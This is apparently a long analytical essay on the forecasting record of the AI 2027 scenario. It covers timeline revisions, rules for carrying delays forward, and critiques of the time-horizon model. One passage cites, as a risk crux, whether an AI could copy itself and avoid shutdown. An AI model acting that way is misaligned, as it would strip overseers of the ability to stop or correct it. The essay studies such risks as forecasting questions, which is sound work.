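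That is a real example of a likelihood ratio close to 1, but the test is weak. It covers five related benchmarks in a single year, and the longer-timelines group contained few real sceptics, since nearly everyone in the survey expected human-level machines by 2040. Epoch also warns that RE-Bench's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code, so a score above the human baseline doesn't mean that AI can automate research.

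*AI 2027* does stand out on revenue. It forecast $18 billion for the leading company alone, more than the survey's median for three companies, and OpenAI's revenue came out higher still. It was written a few months after the survey, with better starting figures, but the forecast was still good, and even people very optimistic about AI progress had mostly failed to predict such high revenue. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who covers AI, has said that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch thinks the survey mostly supports him, with revenue as a possible exception. Faster revenue growth could mean that AI is more useful than sceptics thought, which would bring a takeoff somewhat closer but would not show that AI can do research.

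### Do accurate forecasters hold particular long-run views?

A reader could use the early events to judge which forecasters to trust more, instead of asking what the events themselves imply. If people with good short-term records tend to share a view about the long run, that would be a reason to lean towards it. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that feedback on the accuracy of long-run forecasts is slow and that good short-term stand-ins for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

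The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, ran a tournament in 2022 on threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The 169 participants were experts in those subjects or superforecasters, people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers by 2025.

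Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. On three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension, the experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters had given them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

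Dividing the experts' forecast probability for each result by the other group's gives likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But similar models produced all four results, so the combined ratio is much lower, though probably still above 2.

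The AI experts in the tournament also thought human extinction from AI much more likely than the superforecasters did. But the institute's analysis doesn't support treating the better forecasters of AI progress as better guides to the risk. Across all 38 questions, the institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks, none of them statistically significant. The experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate overall.

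This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because many of the 38 questions were about topics like hydrogen costs and carbon capture, and skill at those might have little to do with judging AI. The study also couldn't show whether accurate forecasters have better long-run views, because nobody yet knows which long-run views are right. It could only show whether accurate forecasters lean towards one side, which they did not.

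In the institute's results, individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that extends the current trend. The authors built the early chapters of *AI 2027* mostly by extending trends, so a judge should compare those chapters with that rule before crediting the authors with unusual foresight.

Near-term AI progress also turned out to be a poor way to settle the argument about risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in spring 2023. Half were worried about AI and ended with a median 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The other half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and ended at 0.12%. The researchers asked them to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

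One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most published scorecards for *AI 2027* concentrate on commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects and progress in many capabilities, which did not seem to be strong cruxes.

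Rosenberg and colleagues use an imaginary sceptic, who puts the risk at 1%, to illustrate how informative their better questions were. She thinks her question has a 20% chance of getting a yes. A yes would raise her estimate to 3.37% and a no would lower it to 0.41%, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of about 3.5. Her opponent starts at 25% and has a different question, also 20% likely to get a yes. A yes would lower his estimate to 6.2%, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 5. Even these questions, which the study counted as useful, leave the two estimates far apart.

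The worried group and the sceptics both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The disagreement about *AI 2027* is similar, in that people can agree on what AI will be able to do and still differ enormously about what follows.

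The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* leaves open how much to trust a group's forecast for 2100 if its forecasts for 2030 turn out to be accurate. The study is also small, it predates most of the progress that AI 2027 describes, and it covers extinction by 2100, not a takeoff in the next few years.

### The same problem in *The Limits to Growth*

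Forecasters outside AI have faced this problem too. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and two colleagues, used a computer model of population, industry, food, resources and pollution to describe several futures up to 2100. In the "standard run", where the world carries on as before, industry and population collapse during the 21st century.

Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, checked three of the scenarios against 30 years of data in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). The standard run fitted best. That fit did not confirm the run's later collapse, because Turner's data covered only the period of growth and ended decades before the collapse.

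Gaya Herrington repeated the comparison with later data and four scenarios in *Update to limits to growth* (2021). The standard run was no longer one of the two best fits. One of those two ends in a collapse caused by pollution, and the other, in which technology improves quickly, has declines but no collapse. The differences between scenarios were often still small, and Herrington noted that they diverge much more after 2020. So nearly half a century of data had not shown whether the world was heading for a collapse.

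In Herrington's comparison with the data, the scenario in which society deliberately limits growth fitted worst. Similarly, the early record of *AI 2027* is strongest as evidence against a stall. The main difference is that the scenarios in *The Limits to Growth* ran close together for about 50 years, while the scenario in *AI 2027* starts to depart from the trend less than two years after publication. Even if events take twice as long, readers will get the more informative evidence fairly soon.

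### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario as a track record

Supporters of *AI 2027* often point to Kokotajlo's success with *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he posted in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo (2021) used much the same method as *AI 2027*, writing each year's history on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The story included chatbots that were fun to talk to, and a loss of enthusiasm in 2024 after the high hopes of the previous two years were not met.

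In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), a reader graded every prediction for 2022 to 2024. The table corrects a small addition error in the post's totals.

| Year | Correct | Ambiguous or partly correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The grader rightly called the results impressive. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI of 2021 could add single-digit numbers correctly only about half the time, even with a lot of help. But the share of correct predictions fell as the story got further from when it was written, and five of the seven errors were in 2024. With 35 predictions, this could partly be chance, but we would also expect it when each year of a story builds on the last. The 2027 chapters of *AI 2027* are about as far from its publication as the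 2023 predictions were from August 2021, and they cover a period its authors consider harder to predict.

Clara Collier also reviewed the later years with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate". One error was his prediction of a rise in AI propaganda, which never came. Kokotajlo told readers of Second Thoughts that his remark about propaganda being less effective than feared referred to the 2021 scenario, since *AI 2027* doesn't really show AI propaganda by mid-2026. The miss is therefore part of his personal record and shouldn't count against *AI 2027*.

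One author's success can be partly luck. If 20 people had written such scenarios, and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by chance, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of them did. Readers would hear about that one and forget the other 19. This worry is smaller for Kokotajlo than for most successful forecasters, because people noticed him before most of the results came in. OpenAI hired him about a year after the post, when its predictions for 2023 and 2024 were still untested.

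Kokotajlo did much better in his 2021 post than the public would have done, but perhaps not much better than other insiders, some of whom don't expect a takeoff. He has recalled that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic at the time thought the post seemed about right. He describes good forecasting as paying attention to the right things before others do and then making fairly basic extrapolations. That skill is a good reason to take the early chapters of *AI 2027* seriously, but it has less to do with predicting what happens when AI starts doing the research. He has said that *AI 2027* feels more speculative to him than the earlier scenario did.

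Kokotajlo had meant to continue his 2021 story until it reached a singularity, extinction or utopia, and he posted the first five years to get feedback on how to go on. The promised sequel became *AI 2027*. His good record so far is therefore only on the years before a takeoff.

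## Carrying an early delay forward to later milestones

By the end of 2025, nine months after *AI 2027* came out, real progress had covered about 65% of the ground the scenario covers in those months. That put it roughly where the scenario stands in late September 2025, about three months behind. Anyone predicting the later milestones has to decide how that delay affects events that are still a year or two away.

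The simplest rule is a constant shift, which adds the same lag to every later date. A three-month shift moves the takeoff from January–December 2027 to April 2027–March 2028.

A proportional stretch is the rule that put the full automation of coding in December 2027 at a pace of 65%. It divides the time since publication by the pace:

new date = publication date + (story date − publication date) ÷ pace

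At the same pace of 0.65, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029. AI 2027 places it at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication, and 33 ÷ 0.65 is about 51 months. The AI Futures Project published these dates in its February 2026 grading.

The project then used its takeoff model to adjust the stretched dates. AI progress depends on rapid growth in computing power and the number of researchers, and the project expects both to grow more slowly in future. It set the model to produce the stretched dates without this slowdown, then added the slowdown, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

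| Rule | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* as written | January 2027 | December 2027 | 12 months |
| Constant shift of 3 months | April 2027 | March 2028 | 12 months |
| Proportional stretch at 0.65 | December 2027 | Mid-2029 | About 18 months |
| Stretch plus slower growth | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 24 months |

All three rules start from the same measurement, but they give dates for superintelligence more than two years apart. The choice of rule therefore affects the date more than whether the pace was 0.60 or 0.70.

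The adjustment for slower growth makes a late takeoff even later, because a delay pushes it into years when companies can no longer expand as fast. In comments on the post that introduced the newer model, an author at the AI Futures Project said this is also why the group could become less confident if AI progress turns out to be slow. The remaining probability would then spread over more years. The model leaves out the possibility that AI could speed up chip design, which would work in the other direction.

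The projected date also depends on the starting month. The project counts the takeoff from January 2027, but the superhuman coder arrives in March. At a pace of 0.65, mid-March 2027 becomes April 2028, four months later than the published start. January is defensible if the takeoff starts with the slightly weaker Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

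### The same rules in August 2026

In August, about 16 months after publication, the AI Futures Project graded progress at 75% of the story's pace. Reality had covered 12 months of the story, so the lag had grown to four months. If the lag stays at four months, the takeoff falls between May 2027 and April 2028. If the 75% pace continues, it falls between August 2027 and December 2028. The project's August post gave mid-2027 for the Automated Coder at this pace, and early 2028 at 60%. Its full range of 70–90% would give March to October 2027.

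The news between February and August was bad for the scenario under one rule and good under the other. A constant shift moved the projected start of the takeoff a month later, because events had fallen another month behind the scenario. A stretch moved it four months earlier, because events had been falling behind more slowly than before.

If the two grades are comparable, they can be used to calculate the pace between them. Events had covered 5.85 months of the story by the end of 2025 (9 × 0.65) and 12 months by August (16 × 0.75). That is 6.15 months of story in seven months, a pace of 0.88. If this pace continues, the Automated Coder would arrive in June 2027.

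The 0.88 figure is uncertain, though, because the two grades cover different lists of predictions and each has a wide range. The highest February figure (84%) and the lowest August one (70%) give a pace of 0.52 for the months between, while the lowest February figure (58%) and the highest August one (90%) give 1.31.

Kokotajlo was struck that the stretched dates roughly matched the results of the project's three other forecasting methods. This agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement among four independent methods, because the same person guessed the parameters for the other three. Project members admit they could have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of the stretched date.

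### Earned schedule

Project managers use the same formula as the proportional stretch. Walt Lipke, who managed software work for the US Air Force, introduced it in 2003 under the name "earned schedule". To forecast when a project will finish, the manager divides its planned length by its pace against the plan.

In 2007, Mario Vanhoucke and Stephan Vandevoorde tested the method on many simulated projects and found that, on average, it predicted the finishing date better than the older methods they compared it with. It works best when the tasks form something close to a single chain, because a late task then delays everything after it. *AI 2027* is such a chain, which is a reason for stretching its dates.

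Early readings are less reliable. Kym Henderson and Ofer Zwikael studied real projects in 2008 and found that performance ratios often didn't settle until late in the work. By the end of 2025, events had reached only 18% of the way through the story up to December 2027, and by August 2026 they had reached 36%. A project manager would treat a finishing date based on either reading as provisional.

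The comparison with projects also has a limit. An office block that is 36% built will mostly be finished by the same kind of workers at about the same speed. In AI 2027, AI systems take over the work during 2027, so the speed of human researchers in 2025 is a poor guide to how long the rest will take.

### A low level and a slow rate

A constant shift is right when something has set progress back once and growth has since returned to normal, while a stretch is right when growth is slower than in the story. The project's forecasts of coding uplift give a numerical example of the difference.

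The project's simplest forecast assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus 1, doubles at regular intervals. In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20x when the Automated Coder arrives. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

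| Coding uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Months until 20x |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 21 |
| 1.5x | 5 months | 26 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 44 |
| 4x | 5 months | 13 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 15 |

The other values come from the evidence Kokotajlo considered. He treats 1.04x, from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift, partly because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. The 4x is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, and the project suspects that employees overestimate their uplift. The 3.5 months comes from the growth in those estimates, corrected for how unusually far Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's trend.

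Halving the current gain, from 2x to 1.5x, delays the 20x target by exactly one doubling, or five months. It would delay a 100x target by the same five months. An error in the level of uplift therefore shifts every later date equally, while an error in the doubling time shifts later dates by more, because it lengthens every doubling still to come.

The project's worst score in February was a pace of 0.17 for AI R&D uplift. Stretching the story at that pace would put the start of the takeoff in 2035. But if Kokotajlo is right that the prediction was wrong only about the starting level, stretching is the wrong rule, even though the measurement is reasonable, and the delay should be carried forward as a constant shift. In the earlier invented example, that keeps the lag at seven and a half months.

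One reader of the August post argued that however much AI speeds up human coders, the speedup doesn't show that AI can work without them, and that evidence of independent work should count for far more. This is a fair objection to the 20x threshold, but the choice of threshold matters less than it seems as long as uplift keeps growing. The project's full model puts the Automated Coder at 32x, which takes only three or four months longer to reach than 20x.

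### How a low start delays a feedback loop

The constant doubling time above leaves out the feedback from AI speeding up AI research. A small invented model can include it.

Suppose the gain in AI R&D uplift doubles with every six months of research at ordinary, unassisted speed. As in *AI 2027*, AI speeds up only the algorithmic half of progress. An uplift of 4x therefore makes total progress 2.5 times as fast, and the company gets through six months of ordinary research in less than two and a half. If the gain grows from a to b, the time it takes is:

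months = 6 × log₂ [ b/(1 + b/2) ÷ a/(1 + a/2) ]

In AI 2027, uplift is 1.5x in early 2026, 4x when the superhuman coder arrives, and 50x with Agent-4. Between the first two, the gain (uplift minus 1) grows from 0.5 to 3. Dividing each gain by the average of 1 and the uplift gives 0.4 and 1.2. That is a threefold increase, or log₂(3) = 1.58 doublings, which takes 9.5 months at six months per doubling.

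| Case | From 1.5x to 4x | From 4x to 50x |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.5 months | 4.1 months |
| Uplift is really 1.25x at the start | 14.6 months | 4.1 months |
| Uplift is 1.5x, but research yields gains at 65% of the speed | 14.6 months | 6.3 months |
| Baseline without feedback | 15.5 months | 24.2 months |

In the second row, the real starting gain is half what people thought, and the superhuman coder arrives five months late. In the third row, the starting gain is right but progress is slower, and the coder is also five months late. Someone who knew only the coder's arrival date couldn't tell these cases apart, but going from there to the later milestones takes as long as in the baseline in the second row and about 50% longer in the third.

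So the early pace is weak evidence about the length of the takeoff. Stretching the whole story at 0.65 assumes that whatever slowed AI down in 2025 will slow it down equally in 2027, when different people and machines will be doing the research. The bottom row shows that the length depends much more on whether the feedback works at all, and a grade for 2025 is almost no evidence about that.

Some obstacles that would lengthen a takeoff don't slow anything down yet. The AI Futures Project has made two corrections for such obstacles, neither of which came from grading the scenario. Until 2026, its model ignored the time a company needs to retrain its AI to benefit from a better algorithm. That time hardly matters at the ordinary pace of progress. But if algorithms were improving ten times as fast and retraining took two months, 20 months' worth of improvements would pile up before a newly trained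 AI could use them. Adding retraining made the project's predicted takeoffs somewhat slower. Brendan Halstead, a member of the project, suspected that the model misses other steps that companies can't hurry, so he also imposed a minimum of six months on a quarter of his simulated takeoffs.

Kokotajlo doesn't seem to trust applying the stretch to the takeoff either. In February, the model-based dates implied a two-year takeoff, but his own median was about one year.

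### Titotal's critique of the original model

The scenario's dates also relied on superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before, even without any help from AI researchers. The original model in Lifland and Jurkovic started from a time horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the last. Both put most of the remaining probability on ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time.

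In June 2025, titotal, a physicist, called this model bad and objected that its date for an infinite time horizon hardly depends on how capable AI is today. If the first doubling takes t months and each later one takes d times as long as the one before, then n doublings take t × (1 − dⁿ) ÷ (1 − d) months. When d is less than 1, dⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so even infinitely many doublings take only t ÷ (1 − d) months, whatever the starting horizon. With t = 4.5 and d = 0.9, that is 45 months, or until about the end of 2028.

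The table applies the formula to a superhuman coder that needs a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours), Lifland's median estimate. It leaves out any speed-up from AI assistance and the few months Lifland added for making the AI cheap and fast.

| Assumptions | Superexponential | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 15 minutes, first doubling 4.5 months | 37 months | 73 months |
| Starting horizon of 7.5 minutes | 38 months | 78 months |
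| Starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds | 45 months | 234 months |
| First doubling takes 5.5 months | 45 months | 90 months |
| Each doubling takes 8% less time, not 10% | 42 months | Does not apply |

Titotal was right that the starting horizon hardly matters in the superexponential part. Cutting it by a factor of 60 billion delays the coder by only eight months, about as much as adding one month to the first doubling. The required horizon matters little too. Jurkovic thought six weeks of work would be enough, which is 83 times lower than Lifland's target, but the model reaches it only eight months sooner. In the exponential part, though, each halving of the starting horizon adds 4.5 months.

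If a forecaster enters a time horizon half as long as expected and changes nothing else, the superexponential curve delays the superhuman coder by less than a month. The problem is that almost any early shortfall would then have little effect on the model's forecast.

In a long reply in December 2025, AI Futures Notes accepted the mathematics but argued that forecasters who lower the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. On this view, how hard a doubling is depends on how capable AI already is, not on the date. An AI with half the horizon is therefore at an earlier point on the same curve, and the whole curve should shift later.

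That makes the delay constant. With the original numbers, the doubling before the first would have taken 4.5 ÷ 0.9, or 5 months, so an AI that starts one doubling behind reaches every later horizon five months late. That is much more sensible than a delay of less than a month. Starting from 15 nanoseconds would add about 160 years. The assumption is absurd, but it at least moves the forecast in the right direction. The reply answers the objection for anyone who follows its advice, but the published model didn't follow it.

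### What the authors corrected

Titotal also found that the model, when run backwards, implied that AI had made past research slower than it would have been without AI. The cause was a bug in how the code interpolated AI R&D uplift between 1.1x in 2025 and 8.5x for the superhuman coder. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87x, at the halfway point. The code instead interpolated the whole multiplier, which gives √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06x.

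The model had therefore greatly overestimated AI's help in the middle years, which started the feedback loop too early. Fixing this one bug delayed the median date for the superhuman coder by about nine months. It is the best real example of how much a feedback loop depends on uplift that nobody can observe directly.

The authors paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. The fixes they made in response, plus a few they came up with themselves, moved the median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, using Lifland's estimates. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The 27-month shift in the median is more than twice the 11 months that the pace measured in 2025, 0.65, adds to the start of the takeoff.

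The AI 2027 team now thinks it should have given superexponential growth a probability above 45%, although its newer model puts the superhuman coder later overall. Its main argument is that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so the trend has to become infinite at some point. The team also argues that planning, and noticing and correcting mistakes, matter more in long tasks than in short ones, and that these skills carry over from one long task to another.

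Lifland tried to check the 10% against his own experience of coding. He estimated how much harder some jumps in task length are than others before looking at what his answers implied. Comparing the step from one to four hours with the step from one to four weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 30%. The gap shows how uncertain the most important number is. He chose a median of 8% for the new model because a figure like 30% fitted the past badly. Used from the start, 30% would have made the time horizon infinite by mid-2026.

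Another physicist, responding to the project's post about the newer model, rejected the argument from infinity. He or she pointed out that chess programs beat every human but don't solve infinitely long puzzles. This reader expected plain exponential growth and thought a horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo replied that this was a reasonable view and that users of the model could select it.

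The two views give similar dates. A working month is 160 hours, which is 9.3 doublings from 15 minutes and takes 42 months at 4.5 months per doubling. Lifland's superexponential route to ten years takes 37 months. People who disagree about whether time horizons will become infinite can still agree to within half a year on when to expect a superhuman coder, as long as they also disagree about how long a task it must be able to do.

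The evidence so far doesn't settle how the time-horizon curve bends. The AI 2027 team conceded in December 2025 that the recent speed-up in time horizons was weak evidence for their view. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering) argues that progress on the 50% horizon is already well into its superexponential phase. If that's right, anyone who projects an average pace forward will predict later milestones too late. But an AI can keep retrying easily checked tasks until it succeeds, so fast progress on them may not carry over to research.

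Partly because people disagree so strongly about this, the project stopped relying on time horizons alone in August 2026. It now combines them with forecasts based on coding uplift and on revenue, and gives uplift the most weight. As the earlier calculation showed, a lower level of uplift now moves the date by a sensible amount, but uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon.

### What pauses do to the arithmetic

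The project did not explicitly adopt the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible until August 2026. Its earlier supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some authors had assumed they did not. The 2025 supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic was just as unclear. Its heading excluded slowdowns by governments or companies, but it also included an overall forecast adjusted for geopolitics.

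The condition excludes delays like OpenAI's training pause and dropped release in September 2026, but a grader who compares the scenario with the calendar will count them.

Suppose AI runs at 0.75 of the story's pace except for a two-month halt, and a judge measures its progress at the end of 2026. In 19 working months out of 21, AI covers 14.25 months of the story, so the measured pace is 14.25 ÷ 21, or 0.68. Stretching the story's timeline to match that pace puts superintelligence in late April 2029. Leaving the halt out of the measurement gives a pace of 0.75, and stretching the timeline to match that and then adding two months gives early February 2029. The first method is wrong because it assumes companies will keep pausing at the same rate. With a six-month halt, the same error adds nearly a year.

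After one serious incident, further pauses are more likely, and stronger safeguards could slow ordinary work as well. A reader should estimate these effects directly and add them to the forecast, because a pace measured before the first pause contains no information about them.

One company's pause may also delay the field by less than the length of the pause. If OpenAI stops for two months and its closest rival is two months behind, the rival catches up by the time OpenAI resumes. Progress at the frontier stops for up to two months, and a different company may then lead. If the rival is closer behind, the delay is shorter. If several companies stop together, the delay is as long as the pause.

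If OpenAI cancels a release, it can still use the model internally to speed up its research, so the feedback loop may continue while public benchmark scores and revenue stall. Someone judging by those public measures would think AI was falling behind the story, even though the feedback loop that drives the takeoff was on the same schedule as before.

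## How much forecasters moved their own dates, and why

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Events did run late in 2025, but most of that year's move seems to have come from a new forecasting model, which would have changed their dates even if every prediction for 2025 had come true on time. Several newspapers nevertheless took the move as an admission that *AI 2027* had got its timing wrong.

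The table gives forecasters' medians for three milestones that people often mix up: the Superhuman Coder (SC), the slightly weaker Automated Coder (AC), and AGI. The AI Futures Project defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A dash means there is no clear figure for that milestone and date.

| Forecaster | Milestone | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
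|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AC | – | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | – |
| Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | November 2028 |
| Lifland | SC | 2030 | – | – | – |
| Lifland | AC | – | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | – |
| Lifland | AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 | – |
| Jurkovic | SC | 2028 | – | – | – |
| Jurkovic | AGI | – | End of 2029 | – | – |
| FutureSearch | SC | 2032 | 2032 | 2031 | – |

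Most of the dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland come from their own posts. The April 2026 AGI dates come from applying the shift of about 1.5 years that Kokotajlo reported. The November 2028 date is from Kokotajlo's forecast page, as quoted by a reader of the AI Futures Project's August update. Jurkovic's dates come second-hand from FutureSearch. FutureSearch's 2032 date was a group forecast, and the 2031 date comes from one member who revised it in a blog post.

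FutureSearch charts all these forecasts as SC medians, but the 2026 figures for Kokotajlo and Lifland are for AC, so the chart understates how far Lifland moved his date. With his settings, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts AC in late 2030 and SC in December 2031, roughly a year later. His January 2026 median of early 2032 for AC therefore implies about early 2033 for SC. He had moved his SC date back by two and a half to three years, not the one and a half to two shown on the chart.

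### Whether 2027 was ever the median

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, which covers most of the time the team spent writing *AI 2027*. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. Lifland's median was 2038 when the first draft began in January 2024 and 2031 at publication, and it was never 2027.

One version of the project's timelines model gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC), and the other gave 2028. Lifland himself said 2030, because he thought the model might be flawed or missing something. On the AXRP podcast, he said everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year for takeoff, or close to it.

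The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared this most likely year with the date the new model gives when every parameter is at its median. It says they also presented the model's default settings as Kokotajlo's, when they were Lifland's and gave later dates. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

The AI Futures Project admits that the comparison was tricky, because it hadn't prominently reported its old medians or its new most likely year. It wrote to each publication. In a comment under its clarification, one author said that only one publication had replied, and that it denied making any mistake. The newspapers did get it wrong, but the scenario's title, which includes 2027, made the mistake easy to make.

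### What moved the dates in 2025

Kokotajlo moved his date to 2028 in February, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a research benchmark, then added time for the gaps between that benchmark and real work. By August his date was the end of 2029, and in November he said "around 2030" and that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario. Lifland moved his date from 2031 to 2033 in July, citing corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI tools had slowed programmers down. He moved it to 2035 in November because of early results from the new model.

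The new model, published on 31 December, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. A podcast reading of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) preserves an earlier wording that gave the difference as about three years. The three-to-five-year range comes from two versions of the old model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder (SC) if time horizons grew superexponentially and September 2028 if they grew exponentially, while the new one gives December 2031. The project split the five-year difference by cause.

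| Change to the model | Delay to SC |
|---|---|
| 80% time horizons grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 years |
| Other parameter estimates | About 0.4 years |
| AI speeds up research less before SC | About 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | About 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year |

The two-year item has two parts. The old model unintentionally assumed that research never gets harder, so that permanently doubling research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In practice, research gets harder because the easier improvements come first. The old model also overestimated the uplift from AIs between today's and the superhuman coder. The bug that titotal found caused about half of that excess, and an optimistic choice of curve caused the rest.

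Only the 0.6 years clearly came from events running late. That is 12% of the five-year difference, or 18% of the difference from the exponential version of the old model. Even the 0.6 years may be too high, because it leaves out how well Claude Opus 4.5 did on tasks at the 50% success rate. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 also concluded that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overestimating that year's progress.

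These shares describe the model, but personal forecasts also include judgement. In January, Lifland put AC about 1.5 years later than the model did and AGI about 1.5 years earlier, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research and the wider economy.

The share of Kokotajlo's slip due to events is harder to estimate. His median for AGI moved by 29 months, and stretching his April 2025 wait to match the measured pace of 0.65 would have added 21. But the project published that pace in February 2026, after he had moved, and the figure was low partly because the project had lowered its estimate of uplift in early 2025. In December he wrote that he was mostly deferring to the model, and that he still intuitively expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, taking a year or two longer. Events probably explain an eighth to a fifth of Lifland's slip and a larger but uncertain share of Kokotajlo's.

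By contrast, switching from SC to the weaker AC definition made the 2026 dates about a year earlier than they would otherwise have been.

### What moved them back in 2026

In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their AC forecasts about a year and a half earlier. They had shortened their estimates of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

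Lifland's reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update lets us estimate how much each change mattered. With Kokotajlo's settings, a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moves AC from June to October 2028. At that rate, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 moved his date about 12 months earlier. Raising the required horizon from one year to 125 years, which is seven doublings, adds another 14 months, or two months per doubling. Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years to one, which is 1.6 doublings, so that change moved his date about three months earlier. Together, the two cuts account for 15 of the roughly 18 months he moved.

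About two-thirds of Kokotajlo's move came from the shorter doubling time. Part of that change came from METR's new test suite and the forecasters' reanalysis of older measurements. The rest came from Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. Only the new models' results are evidence that AI was improving faster than the forecasters had expected. The forecasters didn't say how much each reason contributed.

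Their choice of curve shape matters more than any of this. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that assuming plain exponential growth would move the AC forecast five years later, to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the same assumption gave 2030.

FutureSearch's move from 2032 to 2031 is less convincing. *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay, 2025) had explained that the group expected later dates because experiments take weeks or months, companies might care more about selling products than about automating research, and a longer timeline gives governments more time to intervene. In 2026, FutureSearch's list of events that matched the story persuaded the member who revised the date that later parts of it were more likely. But most of those matches concern security and the Pentagon, and they are poor evidence about how fast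 experiments run. The government's action against Anthropic is the kind of intervention that FutureSearch had expected to slow AI down, so by its earlier reasoning this was grounds for a later date.

The August update was smaller. The AI Futures Project said its timelines were slightly shorter and that it was somewhat more confident, because its three forecasting methods gave similar dates. According to the reader who quoted the November 2028 median, Kokotajlo's estimated chance of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028. His median can still move earlier if he also gives less probability to very late dates.

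Part of the apparent move since January could also come from the condition, made explicit in August, that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

### Whether the authors moved the goalposts

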